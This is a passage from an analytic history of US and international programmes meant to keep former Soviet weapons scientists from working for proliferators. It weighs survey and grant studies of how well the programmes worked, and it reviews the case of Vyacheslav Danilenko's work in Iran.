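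That November, Congress merged the two programmes' budgets as the Russian Transition Initiatives and gave them $42 million for 2002. The Bush administration had requested only $6.6 million for the NCI. GAO later recorded all four of its recommendations as implemented, although the Department was still "in the process of implementing" one of them.

### Weiner's argument about the agencies

The American programmes did not move significant parts of the Soviet weapons complex into civilian work. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist who studied them for about a decade, examines four, including the ISTC, IPP and the NCI, in *Our Own Worst Enemy?* (2011). She places much of the blame for the failure on the Defense, State and Energy Departments, arguing that each let its own organisational interests override US security needs.

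The fault Weiner describes is more like habit than corruption. Fedchenko (2012), in a review also titled *Our Own Worst Enemy?*, explains that each department "harmonised" its programme with what it already did. Weiner traces some of the trouble to a 1991 dispute in Congress over whether aid to Russia was defence or charity, which helped to keep much of the money in America.

GAO's figures on the NCI are consistent with this. The Energy Department gave its large system of research laboratories the job of creating businesses in Siberia and the Urals. The laboratories charged their usual overheads, assigned scientists to manage the projects and, in Sarov, created work by commissioning research from weapons scientists. This did not require bad faith, because the laboratories knew the Russians and understood research contracts but had no particular knowledge of how to sell products such as barley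 or bar codes.

The argument explains the waste better than the small number of jobs. Even a perfectly run agency would have faced the 45-day permits, the mayor of Zheleznogorsk and the distance to the nearest customer. If the NCI had spent all its $15.9 million on Russia at the same cost per person, it would have engaged about 1,250 people instead of 370.

The earlier article *Preventing Nuclear Entrepreneurship in Russia's Nuclear Cities* (Weiner, 2002) suggested a way round the lack of customers. It recommended that the United States change the job programmes and also pay for more work of public value, such as cleaning up radioactive waste and researching ways to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The cities had plenty of waste, and the people who had made it knew a lot about it. But such work needs continuing government funding, which the NCI was supposed to avoid.

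Fedchenko reports Weiner's finding that the programmes redirected far fewer scientists than intended, but gave both countries openness, contact and goodwill that they would not otherwise have had. Almost no Westerner had set foot in Avangard, for example, before 2000. But Minatom's first deputy minister told GAO that the NCI's slow progress strengthened the position of Russian officials who thought it was a way of getting at weapons secrets. Half-finished job schemes may have built less trust than the laboratories' joint experiments, where each side got what it had been promised.

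### The lapse of the agreement

The NCI kept adding projects after the audit. It helped fund 37 in the 2001 budget year, according to the National Academies, and had 69 under way by September 2003. But in July 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham told Minatom that the United States would not renew the agreement unless Russia gave legal protection to the Americans and American companies working on NCI projects. Arguments over liability had troubled other aid programmes too, and Weiner traces them to decisions Russia made in the early 1990s and later reconsidered.

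The agreement expired on 22 September 2003. Three days earlier, the joint committee had decided to continue the 69 existing projects. At that meeting a Russian official reported that participants in the closed cities had received about $14.5 million since 1999, roughly 20 per cent of the NCI's budget. This was well below the 51 per cent that Congress had demanded for 2001, though the Russians may have left out equipment and travel that the Americans counted as spending on Russia.

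Minatom officially judged that the NCI had not reached its original goals but had laid a foundation for further cooperation. It thought the main mistake had been to attempt specific projects under a general agreement with no precise rules for carrying them out. Rumyantsev and Kholodov, the director and deputy director of the NCI's business advice centre in Snezhinsk, called the success of that centre and the one in Zheleznogorsk obvious.

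The Energy Department still expected the NCI to grow. In an April 2005 account for the National Research Council's *Innovating for Profit in Russia* (2006), it said it was finishing its work in Sarov and Snezhinsk and would expand to Seversk and Zarechny once the two governments signed a new agreement. It was also using what it had learned in the closed cities to find civilian work for weapons experts in Libya and Iraq.

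## Surveys and grant studies of whether the money worked

The ISTC and the American programmes kept good records of what they paid for, but had very little information on whether the payments had made anyone less likely to work for a proliferator. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia that they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective and little systematic assessment of the threat. They added that the fear of a brain drain had faded, perhaps partly because so much aid had gone to preventing it. If so, the programmes looked unnecessary because they had succeeded, but they would have looked just as unnecessary if a brain drain had been avoided by luck.

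### Tikhonov's survey

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who specialised in migration, produced the first detailed figures. He had already studied the closed cities several times in the 1990s, once for RAND. In 1999, the year after the rouble crash, he surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, commissioned the work, and a private foundation paid for it. RFE/RL (2001) noted that he got into areas still closed to Western scholars.

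Tikhonov surveyed employees in the nuclear cities of Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny, and at missile enterprises in Votkinsk, Korolev and Miass, where North Korea had recruited in 1992. The questions covered pay, second jobs, living standards and emigration. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month, which is consistent with reports of the crash's effect on salaries. At the missile enterprises, between 40 and 55 per cent thought they should be earning two or three times as much.

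| Share of specialists who | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| reported worse conditions than in 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| wanted to work abroad (nuclear) or emigrate (missile) | 14% | 25% |
| would move "any place at all" | 6% | no figure |
| would work in another country's military complex | no figure | 21% |

These percentages come from Carnegie's summary, which gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to know how reliable a figure like 6 per cent is.

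The nuclear specialists were worse off on both measures of hardship, yet fewer of them wanted to leave, so poverty alone would not have predicted which group was more willing to go. RFE/RL missed this contrast because it applied the 62 per cent figure to all eight sites. The questions differed slightly, but the wording probably did not create the gap, because emigrating is a bigger step than working abroad. A more likely reason is that the missile enterprises were in or near open cities, with fewer restrictions and more contact with the surrounding region. People in the nuclear cities were used to their fence, and in Ozersk they had just voted to keep it.

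### From a wish to a departure

Most Soviet scientists who emigrated in the 1990s went to the West. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (2026), a study of their careers, lists the destinations as the United States, Western Europe and later Asia, and notes that those who reached America early in the decade often got tenured professorships or their own laboratories. Many of Tikhonov's 14 per cent were probably hoping for something similar, so the figure should not be read as the share of nuclear specialists who were tempted by Iran.

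The 6 per cent who would go anywhere are more worrying. One respondent said the destination did not matter as long as the job paid, since "I will be working, not robbing or killing." The 21 per cent at the missile enterprises who would join another country's military complex are even closer to what Western officials feared, although that country could be one to which Russia was already legally selling arms.

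Far more people must have told the survey they wanted to work abroad than ever left, because leaving required a job offer, an exit permit and a willing family. If 14 per cent of the roughly 75,000 defence workers in the ten nuclear cities wanted to go, that is about 10,500 people. Yet when the survey was published, the engineers from Miass were still the only large group known to have tried to reach a proliferator. Some departures may have gone unnoticed, but thousands of people could not have left fenced towns undetected.

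The survey could also have missed the most dangerous people. Someone already negotiating with a foreign buyer was unlikely to mention it in an interview. A specialist who planned to sell knowledge without emigrating could truthfully have told Tikhonov that they had no wish to move. In their introduction to Tikhonov's report, Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal of Carnegie noted that expertise could leave by fax, telephone or computer, which would be hard to detect. An earlier PONARS Eurasia memo described the risk that scientists living in Russia would sell what they knew on trips abroad.

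The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people would leave, but they are more useful for comparing groups, as long as both groups distort their answers in the same way. Tikhonov's sponsors thought his results called for more aid, and Pikayev later warned, in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares*, that cuts to programmes such as the NCI could increase the risk of a brain drain. But testing whether aid helped required comparing scientists who had received it with those who had not.

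### The Ball-Gerber survey

Ball and Gerber made that comparison. They surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes and asked, among other things, whether they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. About a fifth said they would, as Ball and Gerber (2005) reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. Ball had described the results in a lecture in Washington in December 2004, and Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* gives the breakdown:

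- Half of the respondents had received a Western grant. Of these, 12 per cent would consider going to one of the four countries.
- The other half had never received one, either because they had not applied (38 per cent of the sample) or because the funders had refused them (12 per cent). Of these, 25 per cent would consider going.

Ball concluded that "the programs work."

Two equal groups at 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent, but the lecture report gives an overall figure of 21 per cent, a difference of about 15 people in a sample of 602. Rounding can't explain all of it, but a different way of counting people who skipped a question might.

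The gap between the two groups is much too large for such a slip to matter. Roughly 36 grant recipients were willing, compared with 75 of the other scientists. With about 300 people in each group, the sampling error on the 13-point difference is around 6 points either way. It would be larger, perhaps 10 points, if colleagues at the same institute tended to answer alike, but chance would still be unlikely to explain the difference.

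The survey question was mild. According to the White House budget office, which used the survey in its *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, it concerned a one-year job in the scientists' own profession. A biologist could say yes while thinking of a vaccine laboratory in Tehran, though a year is long enough to teach someone something dangerous.

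Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists in the sample who had worked on weapons were just as willing as the rest, though one might have expected them to be more loyal or more careful about who used their work. The ISTC's American reviewers favoured senior weapons scientists. Nothing in the survey suggests that such people were more easily tempted, so the case for favouring them in funding depends entirely on what they knew.

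The finding is also less secure than it sounds, because a survey of this size could easily miss a modest difference. Minatom would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey included none of its weapons scientists, and nobody from VNIIEF or VNIITF. Applying the results to the closed cities therefore means assuming that a bomb designer in Sarov would have responded to a grant much as a chemist elsewhere did. In Tikhonov's figures, nuclear and missile specialists differed considerably in their wish to leave, which is a reason for some caution about that assumption.

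### Did the grants make the difference?

Western funders chose good scientists with good proposals rather than awarding grants at random, and good scientists have more options. A physicist with a strong record, some English and friends at a German university had less reason to consider working in North Korea, with or without a grant. The State Department also favoured senior scientists, who tend to be older, and the survey found that older scientists were less willing to go in any case.

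American screening probably widened the gap further. If officials turned down ISTC proposals from institutes that were also working with Iranian scientists, people with existing contacts in Iran would be more common among those without grants. The survey would then show a difference even if the money had not changed anyone's mind.

Ball and Gerber partly answer this with one comparison. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones. Both groups had won a competition for money, which removes some of the difference in talent and drive. But the comparison doesn't remove the screening, and it can't separate the effect of the money from that of everything that came with it, such as foreign colleagues and a reputation to protect.

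The refused applicants would have made an even better comparison group, because they had also wanted a grant, but there were only about 70 of them, and the lecture report combines them with the people who never applied. The ISTC also had on file many proposals that met the State Department's criteria but went unfunded for lack of money. The scientists who submitted them would have made a better comparison group still, and someone could have followed them and the funded scientists for a few years. Apparently nobody tried this in the programme's first decade, since Ball describes her study as the first to compare participants and nonparticipants systematically.

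Respondents may also not have answered candidly. Grant recipients had something to lose by saying in an American-sponsored survey that they might work for Iran. Those without a grant risked less, and some may have thought, as Belugin had in 1993, that sounding tempted would bring in money. Both biases would make the grants look more effective than they were.

Fear of the Russian authorities would have pushed both groups towards safe answers. In late 2004 a team from the Russian Academy of Sciences was preparing to study daily life in Ozersk when the FSB, Russia's security service, summoned its members in St Petersburg and accused them of espionage. The FSB later dropped the charges, but the affair derailed the study, as Alimov (2004) reported in *Researchers accused of working for the CIA*. Scientists who knew that sociologists faced such risks had good reason to be careful, so the true share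 who were willing could have been well above a fifth.

The State Department office that ran the American side of the ISTC programme commissioned the survey, and Ball worked for a laboratory that received money from the aid programmes. There is no sign that these ties affected the data, and the published results include the awkward finding that a fifth of the scientists were still willing to go. But some questions were the kind a funder likes to see answered. For example, 61 per cent agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work. This is an opinion about other people, and half of those who agreed had received such a grant.

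Ball and Gerber's survey also came late, in 2003. *From Crisis to Transition*, a Livermore paper based on discussions with Russian nuclear physicists in about 2002, concluded that a scientist could once again earn a decent living from grants, contracts and steadier state funding. The budget office likewise thought that better conditions had made scientists less inclined to work in a "rogue" nation. In 1996 or 1998, when pay was many months late, more of them may have been willing to go and a grant may have made more difference, but the survey could not measure that.

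The grants probably caused some of the 13-point gap, since recipients had less need of a foreign salary and the gap persisted when they were compared with scientists who had Russian grants. It is impossible to tell from these data how much the grants contributed, and most of the likely biases exaggerate their effect.

### The Soros grants

An unrelated charity accidentally came much closer to running a proper experiment. On 9 December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for Soviet science over two years and set up the International Science Foundation to spend it. He wanted the first grants to go out quickly, and the foundation paid them within four months, whereas the ISTC took two years to open. There was no time for expert review, so the foundation automatically gave $500 to any scientist who applied and had published at least three papers in international or leading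 Soviet journals since 1988.

The grant was about a year's salary for a scientist. The average Russian earned roughly $26 a month, and some scientists earned as little as $7. Applicants had to declare that they meant to spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. The foundation could do little to enforce the commitment to research, and many recipients later said they had spent the money on living expenses. More than 26,000 people received the grant, which cost about $13 million in total. The top-ranked recipients, judged by the standing of the journals that had published their three best papers, received another $1,000 to share with their research teams.

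*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) uses the rule to compare scientists with three qualifying papers, who got $500, with colleagues who had two and got nothing. Before the grant, the two groups' careers had looked much the same, and neither group could do much to change its count because the rule covered work mostly finished before the rule existed. If their careers then diverged, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. It improves on Ball and Gerber's comparison because no reviewer had judged one group better or more trustworthy than the other.

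The method is weaker with such a low cutoff. Three papers is 50% more than two, so scientists just above the cutoff may already have been somewhat more productive than those just below it. To address this, Ganguli also compared how each group's output changed after the grants. This removes any constant difference between the groups, but not one that was already growing.

The $500 more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the eligibility cutoff later published. At a rate of three papers in about five years, doubling means roughly one additional paper every 20 months. The grant also kept people in science, mainly outside Moscow, where salaries were lower and other research money was scarcer. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, found that the effects were long-lasting. Grants usually make little measurable difference in rich countries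 because a scientist who misses one can often get another, but scientists in Russia in 1993 often had no alternative.

The grants had mixed effects on emigration, as economic theory would suggest, since $500 could either feed a family for a year or buy a ticket abroad. The individual grants reduced emigration only in Moscow, where leaving was easiest. The team grants seem to have increased it, probably because they kept good scientists publishing and therefore attractive to foreign universities.

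ISTC grants resembled both kinds, since they paid individuals enough to live on and also supported research teams and introduced them to Western colleagues. They may therefore have helped some scientists move to Germany or the United States. Such moves were bad for Russian science but did little harm to the effort against proliferation. Anyone judging a programme by emigration figures would still have counted them as failures.

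### How far this reaches into the weapons institutes

Ganguli studied basic researchers, most of them in the Academy of Sciences. The three-paper rule would have excluded many weapons designers, because much of their best work was secret. Some of the same mechanism may still apply to weapons scientists. Small, quick grants changed what thousands of researchers did next when their salaries had nearly vanished, and a physicist in Snezhinsk in 1996 was at least as short of cash. On the ISTC's later pay scale, $500 was about 24 days' pay for grant work, so even a part-time ISTC grant could be worth several times as much.

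But the $500 mostly influenced whether scientists stayed in research or took another job in Russia. Institute directors told the National Academies committee in 1996 that losing people, especially the young, to commercial work inside the country was hurting science more than emigration was. Sarov and Snezhinsk had few such jobs, so a grant probably did less to keep scientists in research there than in an open city.

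Ganguli's data could not have shown a transfer of weapons knowledge, because the study located scientists through a database of published papers. A scientist who joined a secret programme in North Korea would have stopped publishing, and would have looked the same in the data as a colleague who had left research to open a shop.

### Counting sales that did not happen

Even a randomised trial could not have shown that the grants worked if very few scientists sold anything to proliferators. Suppose that in 1992 Western governments had taken the 60,000 core specialists whom Glenn Schweitzer of the ISTC counted, and paid a randomly chosen half of them for ten years. If one in 5,000 of the unpaid scientists sold something to a proliferator, and the grants halved this rate, there would be six sellers in the unpaid group and three in the paid group. A difference that small would often arise by chance.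 Researchers would also need to find all nine sellers, each of whom would be trying to hide.

Researchers therefore studied scientists' willingness to go, but nobody knows how many of the willing would actually have gone. If Ball and Gerber's 13-point reduction applied to all 9,700 senior weapons scientists whom American grants had employed by the end of 2000, the grants left about 1,260 fewer people willing to go to one of the four countries. If one willing scientist in a hundred would ever have gone, the grants stopped about 13. If it was one in a thousand, they stopped about one. The United States had used $134 million for approved projects by early 2001, so each departure prevented would have cost between about $10 million and more than $100 million. Either amount could be worth spending to stop an enrichment engineer, but not to stop someone who knew little that a buyer could not find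 elsewhere.

The small number of known sales does not show whether the grants worked. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Successful grants could produce this result, but so could exit controls, patriotism and a shortage of buyers, and Ball and Gerber's respondents mostly approved of restrictions on weapons researchers working abroad. The count is also incomplete. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organisation that hid much of the Soviet germ weapons programme, had emigrated, and according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

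The White House budget office ran into the same difficulty when it graded the State Department's programme in 2004. It cited the survey's finding that a fifth of scientists would consider working in a rogue state as proof that the programme was still needed. It also listed the survey as an independent evaluation, although the office under review had commissioned it. The assessment called the programme "instrumental" in keeping weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union, citing as evidence the State Department's own plans from previous years. The programme's performance measures counted things that officials could see, such as the number of institutes taking part (363 in 2002 and 460 in 2004) and the number that no longer needed aid.

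The budget office gave the programme full marks for purpose and planning but 60 per cent for results, and rated it "moderately effective" overall. It wanted more work to show that scientists stayed in peaceful jobs, and asked the State Department to look into tracking them long term. In its progress report on this, the Department mentions a conference to plan the next year's project audits, and some audits in Uzbekistan it had cancelled because the auditors could not get visas.

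## Which scientists helped foreign weapons programmes

About a fifth of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey would have considered working for a proliferator, but there is good evidence of only a handful of former Soviet scientists who did so. The best-documented individual, according to T-invariant's *Playing a Cat-and-Mouse Game with the International Community* (2025), is Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives specialist from VNIITF who went to Iran in about 1996. Even in his case, nobody has established how much he told the Iranians or whether he knew why they wanted the information.

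### Danilenko's contract

Danilenko, born in 1934, spent about thirty years at VNIITF in Snezhinsk, in the group that studied explosions and shock waves. In the early 1960s he and his colleagues used explosives to turn graphite into microscopic diamonds, which manufacturers now put in polishes and lubricants. The institute kept the experiments secret.

Danilenko left in 1989 or 1991, moved to Kyiv and founded a company, ALIT, to make the diamonds. By the mid-1990s he was short of money. In *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, Albright, Brannan and colleagues use internal documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to reconstruct what happened next. In mid-1995 Danilenko contacted the Iranian embassy and offered his knowledge of diamond-making. At the end of the year Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi contacted him, and the two signed a contract.

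Officially, Danilenko's job was to help Iran set up a plant for making diamonds. He also lectured on the physics of explosions. He told the IAEA that he had built a chamber for setting off explosives, but that it was not designed for bomb experiments. The IAEA has not published his fee.

Shahmoradi's positions are the main reason to doubt that he hired Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons specialist, only to make diamond polishing powder. He worked at Sharif University in Tehran, so Danilenko could have taken him for an academic, but he also headed Iran's Physics Research Centre. Several governments told the IAEA that the centre ran an undeclared nuclear programme. Iran said the centre prepared the country for nuclear attacks and advised the Ministry of Defence, which would still make it a military institute.

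### The accusation of 2011

In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran to develop part of a warhead's explosive system and the instruments for testing it. It did not name him, but journalists and Albright's group soon did. The IAEA had confirmed in three separate ways, including from the expert himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002.

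The evidence of what he did there is less direct. A measuring technique in a paper he co-wrote closely resembles one that, according to intelligence from a member state, Iran used in a test in 2003. He had left Iran by then, and the paper was more than a decade old, so the Iranians could have found the method in a library. But he had lectured to them for years, which is a simpler explanation.

Danilenko denied all the important allegations. In a telephone interview with RFE/RL, he called himself a "computer dummy" who understood nothing of nuclear physics and could not have modelled warheads. The IAEA had not accused him of work in either area. The claim about computer modelling seems to have come from press accounts such as the one in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which Worldcrunch translated. His better argument was that the Iranians would not have let him simply say goodbye and leave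 if he had known any of their top secrets. That is a fair point about what he was told, but it has less bearing on what his students did with his lectures, and he admitted to the IAEA that he could not rule out other uses.

Danilenko's chief defender, the journalist Gareth Porter (2011), maintained in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons* that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds from the start of his career. This is hard to accept. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, found that Danilenko's first two open publications, from 1987 and 1989, were about explosions and how to measure them. Danilenko has described his diamond research in the early 1960s but has not said what else he did at VNIITF, which leaves most of three decades unexplained. Gorwitz concedes that the open record does not show how much Danilenko shared with the Iranians.

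Porter's argument about the chamber was stronger. The IAEA believed that Iran had installed a large chamber at the Parchin military complex in 2000, and that its dimensions matched a design in Danilenko's publications. Porter (2011), in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim*, reported that a former IAEA inspector rejected the idea that it was for testing bomb components. Porter also reported in the article that Danilenko firmly denied any part in building it. That denial is hard to reconcile with Danilenko's statement to the IAEA that he had built a chamber in Iran, unless there were two.

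A spokesman for Rosatom, Minatom's successor, denied that it or its enterprises had any role in Iran's nuclear projects beyond the Bushehr power station and medical isotopes, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Denies Iran Link* (2011). This may well be true, but it does not clear Danilenko, who had left the Soviet weapons complex years before and had approached the embassy on his own.

### After the later IAEA reports

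The IAEA was more cautious in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), which replaced "strong indications" with a statement that Iran "could have benefitted" from the expert. Iran now confirmed that he had been in the country from 1996 to 2001 and said he had worked on nanodiamonds. It said the explosive technology was for conventional weapons. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* criticises the IAEA for maintaining the allegation despite this evidence.

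When the IAEA's director general visited the building at Parchin in September 2015, there was no chamber in it. But satellite pictures supported the presence of a large cylindrical object there in the summer of 2000, and soil and dust samples contradicted Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives. Iran had also refurbished the building and scraped the ground around it after inspectors first asked to see it in 2012. Iran might have done this even if it was innocent, but the work destroyed any evidence that could have cleared it.

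Since then the case against Iran has grown stronger. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2021) examined documents seized by Israeli intelligence and concluded in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* that senior Iranian officials decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons. Danilenko, who was in Iran at the time, had told RFE/RL that there was probably no such programme. In early 2025 the IAEA (2025) judged the information about Marivan, the site of the 2003 test, to be consistent with explosive experiments. That May it concluded that three sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). Marivan was one of the three (Institute for Science and International Security, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, 2025). Iran formally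 objected to the report and blamed sabotage for the contamination inspectors had found.

This makes it more likely that Danilenko's teaching ended up in a weapons programme, because there was one and the man who hired him had led part of it. But none of it is new evidence about Danilenko himself, and it does not prove that he knew. Gorwitz's judgement that Danilenko should have had reason to suspect seems right, given his thirty years at VNIITF.

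He was probably not the only one. Arnold and colleagues write that Iran had help from "quite a number of foreign scientists". Some of that help came from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so these scientists were not necessarily all Russian.

### Missile engineers

Police stopped the Miass engineers from going to North Korea, and the other reports of Russian missile specialists going there remain rumours. T-invariant reports that North Korea helped Iran develop ballistic missiles, so Russian skills might have reached Iran through North Korea, but this is only a guess.

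The evidence of teaching is firmer. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, which trains rocket engineers, on grounds of national security. By closing it, the government in effect admitted a problem that it had strong reasons to deny. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon in the Field of Development* (Shalkovskyi, 2002) lists the closure among its examples of knowledge leaving Russia without anyone emigrating.

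### Approaches to chemical and biological scientists

Shalkovskyi, a Ukrainian diplomat, took most of the cases in his master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School from newspapers. The strongest is from The New York Times, which reported in December 1998 that Iran was offering Russian germ-weapons scientists up to $5,000 a month. Most refused, but scientists told the paper that at least five colleagues, among the best in the programme, had gone to Iran. This is hearsay, but it came from people who knew the five and had little to gain by inventing them.

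Iranian delegations proposed scientific exchanges or business and rarely asked for weapons. They were particularly interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. In 1997 one delegation invited the deputy director of a Moscow institute of bioorganic chemistry and some of his colleagues to work in Tehran for a while. The institute declined, but the deputy director could not say whether any of his staff had accepted privately, since 15 per cent of the institute's researchers left that year.

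Other claims about Iran are weaker. In 1999 an Iranian opposition group named a general who, it said, had recruited several Russians, some on one-year contracts. The Sunday Times wrote in 1995 that Russian experts had given Iran's biological weapons programme a "quantum leap forward", but according to Shalkovskyi's own table of national programmes, Iran had still produced only small amounts of these weapons by 1999.

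Syria took a more official route, agreeing with Russia in 1992 to set up a centre for ecological protection that would also study defence against chemical weapons. Three of the Russians there had reportedly worked on novichok, a family of Soviet nerve agents. An Israeli defence minister claimed that the centre helped Syria to make nerve gas, and a London-based Arabic newspaper later claimed that Syria had loaded novichok into warheads. In 1995 Russia's security service accused a former general of the country's chemical troops of shipping 800 kilograms of ingredients for chemical weapons to Syrian buyers, but the authorities later dropped the charges.

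Stories of smallpox samples smuggled to Iraq and North Korea come from unnamed American intelligence sources and remain unconfirmed. The number of emigrants is also uncertain. A Pentagon adviser said that about 3,000 scientists had emigrated from Biopreparat between 1992 and 1995, whereas *Issues in Science and Technology* gave 300. Since the figures differ by a factor of ten, one of them is probably a copying error.

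### How knowledge left, and what a grant could do

| Route | Best example | Evidence | What a grant could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emigration | Five biologists in Iran | Colleagues' statements to a newspaper | The need to leave |
| Consulting abroad | Danilenko | He and Iran both confirm the work, but not its use for weapons | The need for income, if the scientist still qualified |
| Remote advice | No confirmed case | Warnings from officials and scholars | The need for income, but nobody could check |
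| Training foreign students | Iranians in St Petersburg | Russia closed the course | Very little |
| State or institute contracts | The Syrian centre | An official agreement; the weapons link is an allegation | The institute's calculation, not Moscow's |

The grants were designed for someone still at an institute who was thinking of leaving for money. Because the Americans screened proposals, a director also had to weigh a contract from Iran against money from the ISTC. This probably had more effect than the cash had on any one scientist, though there is no record of how many directors turned Iran down for that reason.

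Neither the brain-drain programmes nor Russia's exit rules covered Danilenko. He had left VNIITF before the ISTC existed, was running a private company, and lived in Kyiv, where the ISTC's sister centre was only getting started in 1995. Even if he had stayed in Russia, the usual five-year travel ban would have run out by about 1996.

Remote advice is the kind of help most likely to have gone unnoticed, because scientists could give it without moving away. Shalkovskyi writes that some sold their expertise by modem from their old desks, but he names nobody. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

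### Why there was no exodus

Shalkovskyi concludes that chemical and biological specialists left for countries of concern only "to a very limited degree", and he partly credits the aid programmes. He does not compare scientists who received aid with those who did not.

The timing suggests that aid was not the main reason there was no exodus of weapons scientists. There was none in the two years before the ISTC opened, when the American laboratories' contracts could have supported a few hundred of them at most. Aid may have mattered more between 1996 and 1998, when wage arrears were at their worst and thousands of scientists had grants.

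The grants also could not have outbid a serious buyer. A scientist who spent 20 days of a month on an ISTC project earned a little over $400, less than a tenth of the $5,000 a month Iran was reportedly offering. A grant could make it bearable to say no, but the scientists who did so must have had other reasons as well, perhaps patriotism, fear of the security service, or families who did not want to live in Tehran.

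Older scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey were less willing to go abroad, and the weapons institutes employed many of them, but age explains less than this suggests. Danilenko was about 61 when he approached the embassy. Older scientists may leave because their pensions no longer cover their bills, and those who have retired have no job to lose.

Russian controls worked well against scientists who had to leave a closed city and fly abroad, but were much less effective against those who could contact foreigners by telephone. In March 1992 Igor Domaradskij, a senior biologist from the germ-weapons institute at Obolensk, offered his services to the Chinese and North Korean embassies in Moscow. According to Shalkovskyi, the Russian authorities found out only in 1996.

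Neither embassy replied to his request for work, although he was one of the best-qualified people in the Soviet programme. The two governments may have suspected a trap, or had no use for him. Iran took about half a year to answer Danilenko. With so few buyers, each slow or suspicious, many scientists who were willing to sell their expertise would never have found a customer.

Foreign weapons programmes could also get help from Khan's network. The IAEA found that the network had helped Iran with uranium enrichment, given it a document on shaping uranium metal for a weapon, and supplied Libya with a similar package. A state without bomb material needed this kind of help first. A warhead designer from Sarov could provide only one of the requirements for a new nuclear state that Dennis lists in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. His list,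 which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists and chemists, computers, money, a test site, and institutions that can run a very large project.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* discusses where proliferators found their workforce if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet scientists. Much of Iran's was home-grown. The IAEA noticed that groups at two Iranian universities had published research on neutrons that would also be useful in a weapons programme.

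The feared exodus of weapons scientists probably failed to happen mainly because there were few buyers for their expertise, a lone specialist was of limited use, and the closed cities had exit controls. All three conditions were in place in 1992, before the aid money arrived. The aid was a secondary factor that helped keep scientists from selling their expertise during the worst years of the decade.

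### What one specialist can carry

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that a single defector is of limited use. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they disputed the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They argued that building the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as written instructions, and that a society could lose this tacit knowledge. If the designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of it, even with the archives open.

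Stolen documents are less useful to a proliferator than they seem because they don't convey tacit knowledge, which is acquired mainly by hiring people. A defector may therefore be more useful than a set of blueprints. But Soviet weapons work was divided among teams, so a specialist from the explosives group would bring practical judgement about explosives and know very little about plutonium.

Gorwitz thinks this can be enough. Iran already had organisations working on related problems, and in his view Danilenko's experience could have spared them years of research. Albright and colleagues go further, inferring from the system's sophistication that Iran was unlikely to have designed it alone. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on outsiders' estimates of what Iranian engineers could do. Iran dates its own work on the technology to the mid-1990s, around the time Danilenko arrived.

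Both sides can find support in what happened afterwards. According to the IAEA, Iran's weapons work did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, despite Danilenko's five or six years there. Arnold and colleagues, working from the seized archive, thought Iran had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood. Senior Iranian officials also ordered a halt in late 2003, so nobody can say how long the remaining steps would have taken. If Danilenko saved Iran years, it was on one component, and only because the Iranians had their own physicists, a budget and a source of enrichment technology. If the North Koreans had answered Domaradskij in 1992, they would have needed similar resources for germ weapons before he could have helped them much.

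## Russia's recovery and the end of the programmes, 2000–2026

Western grants helped some weapons scientists through the 1990s, but Russian money ended the wage crisis. For an audit published in December 2007, GAO interviewed officials at 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that worked with IPP, the Energy Department's programme for turning weapons research into commercial products. Officials at 14 of them said salaries arrived regularly, funding had grown and there was little danger of scientists leaving for countries of concern. Many were more worried about losing people to the United States and Western Europe.

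### Where the wages came from

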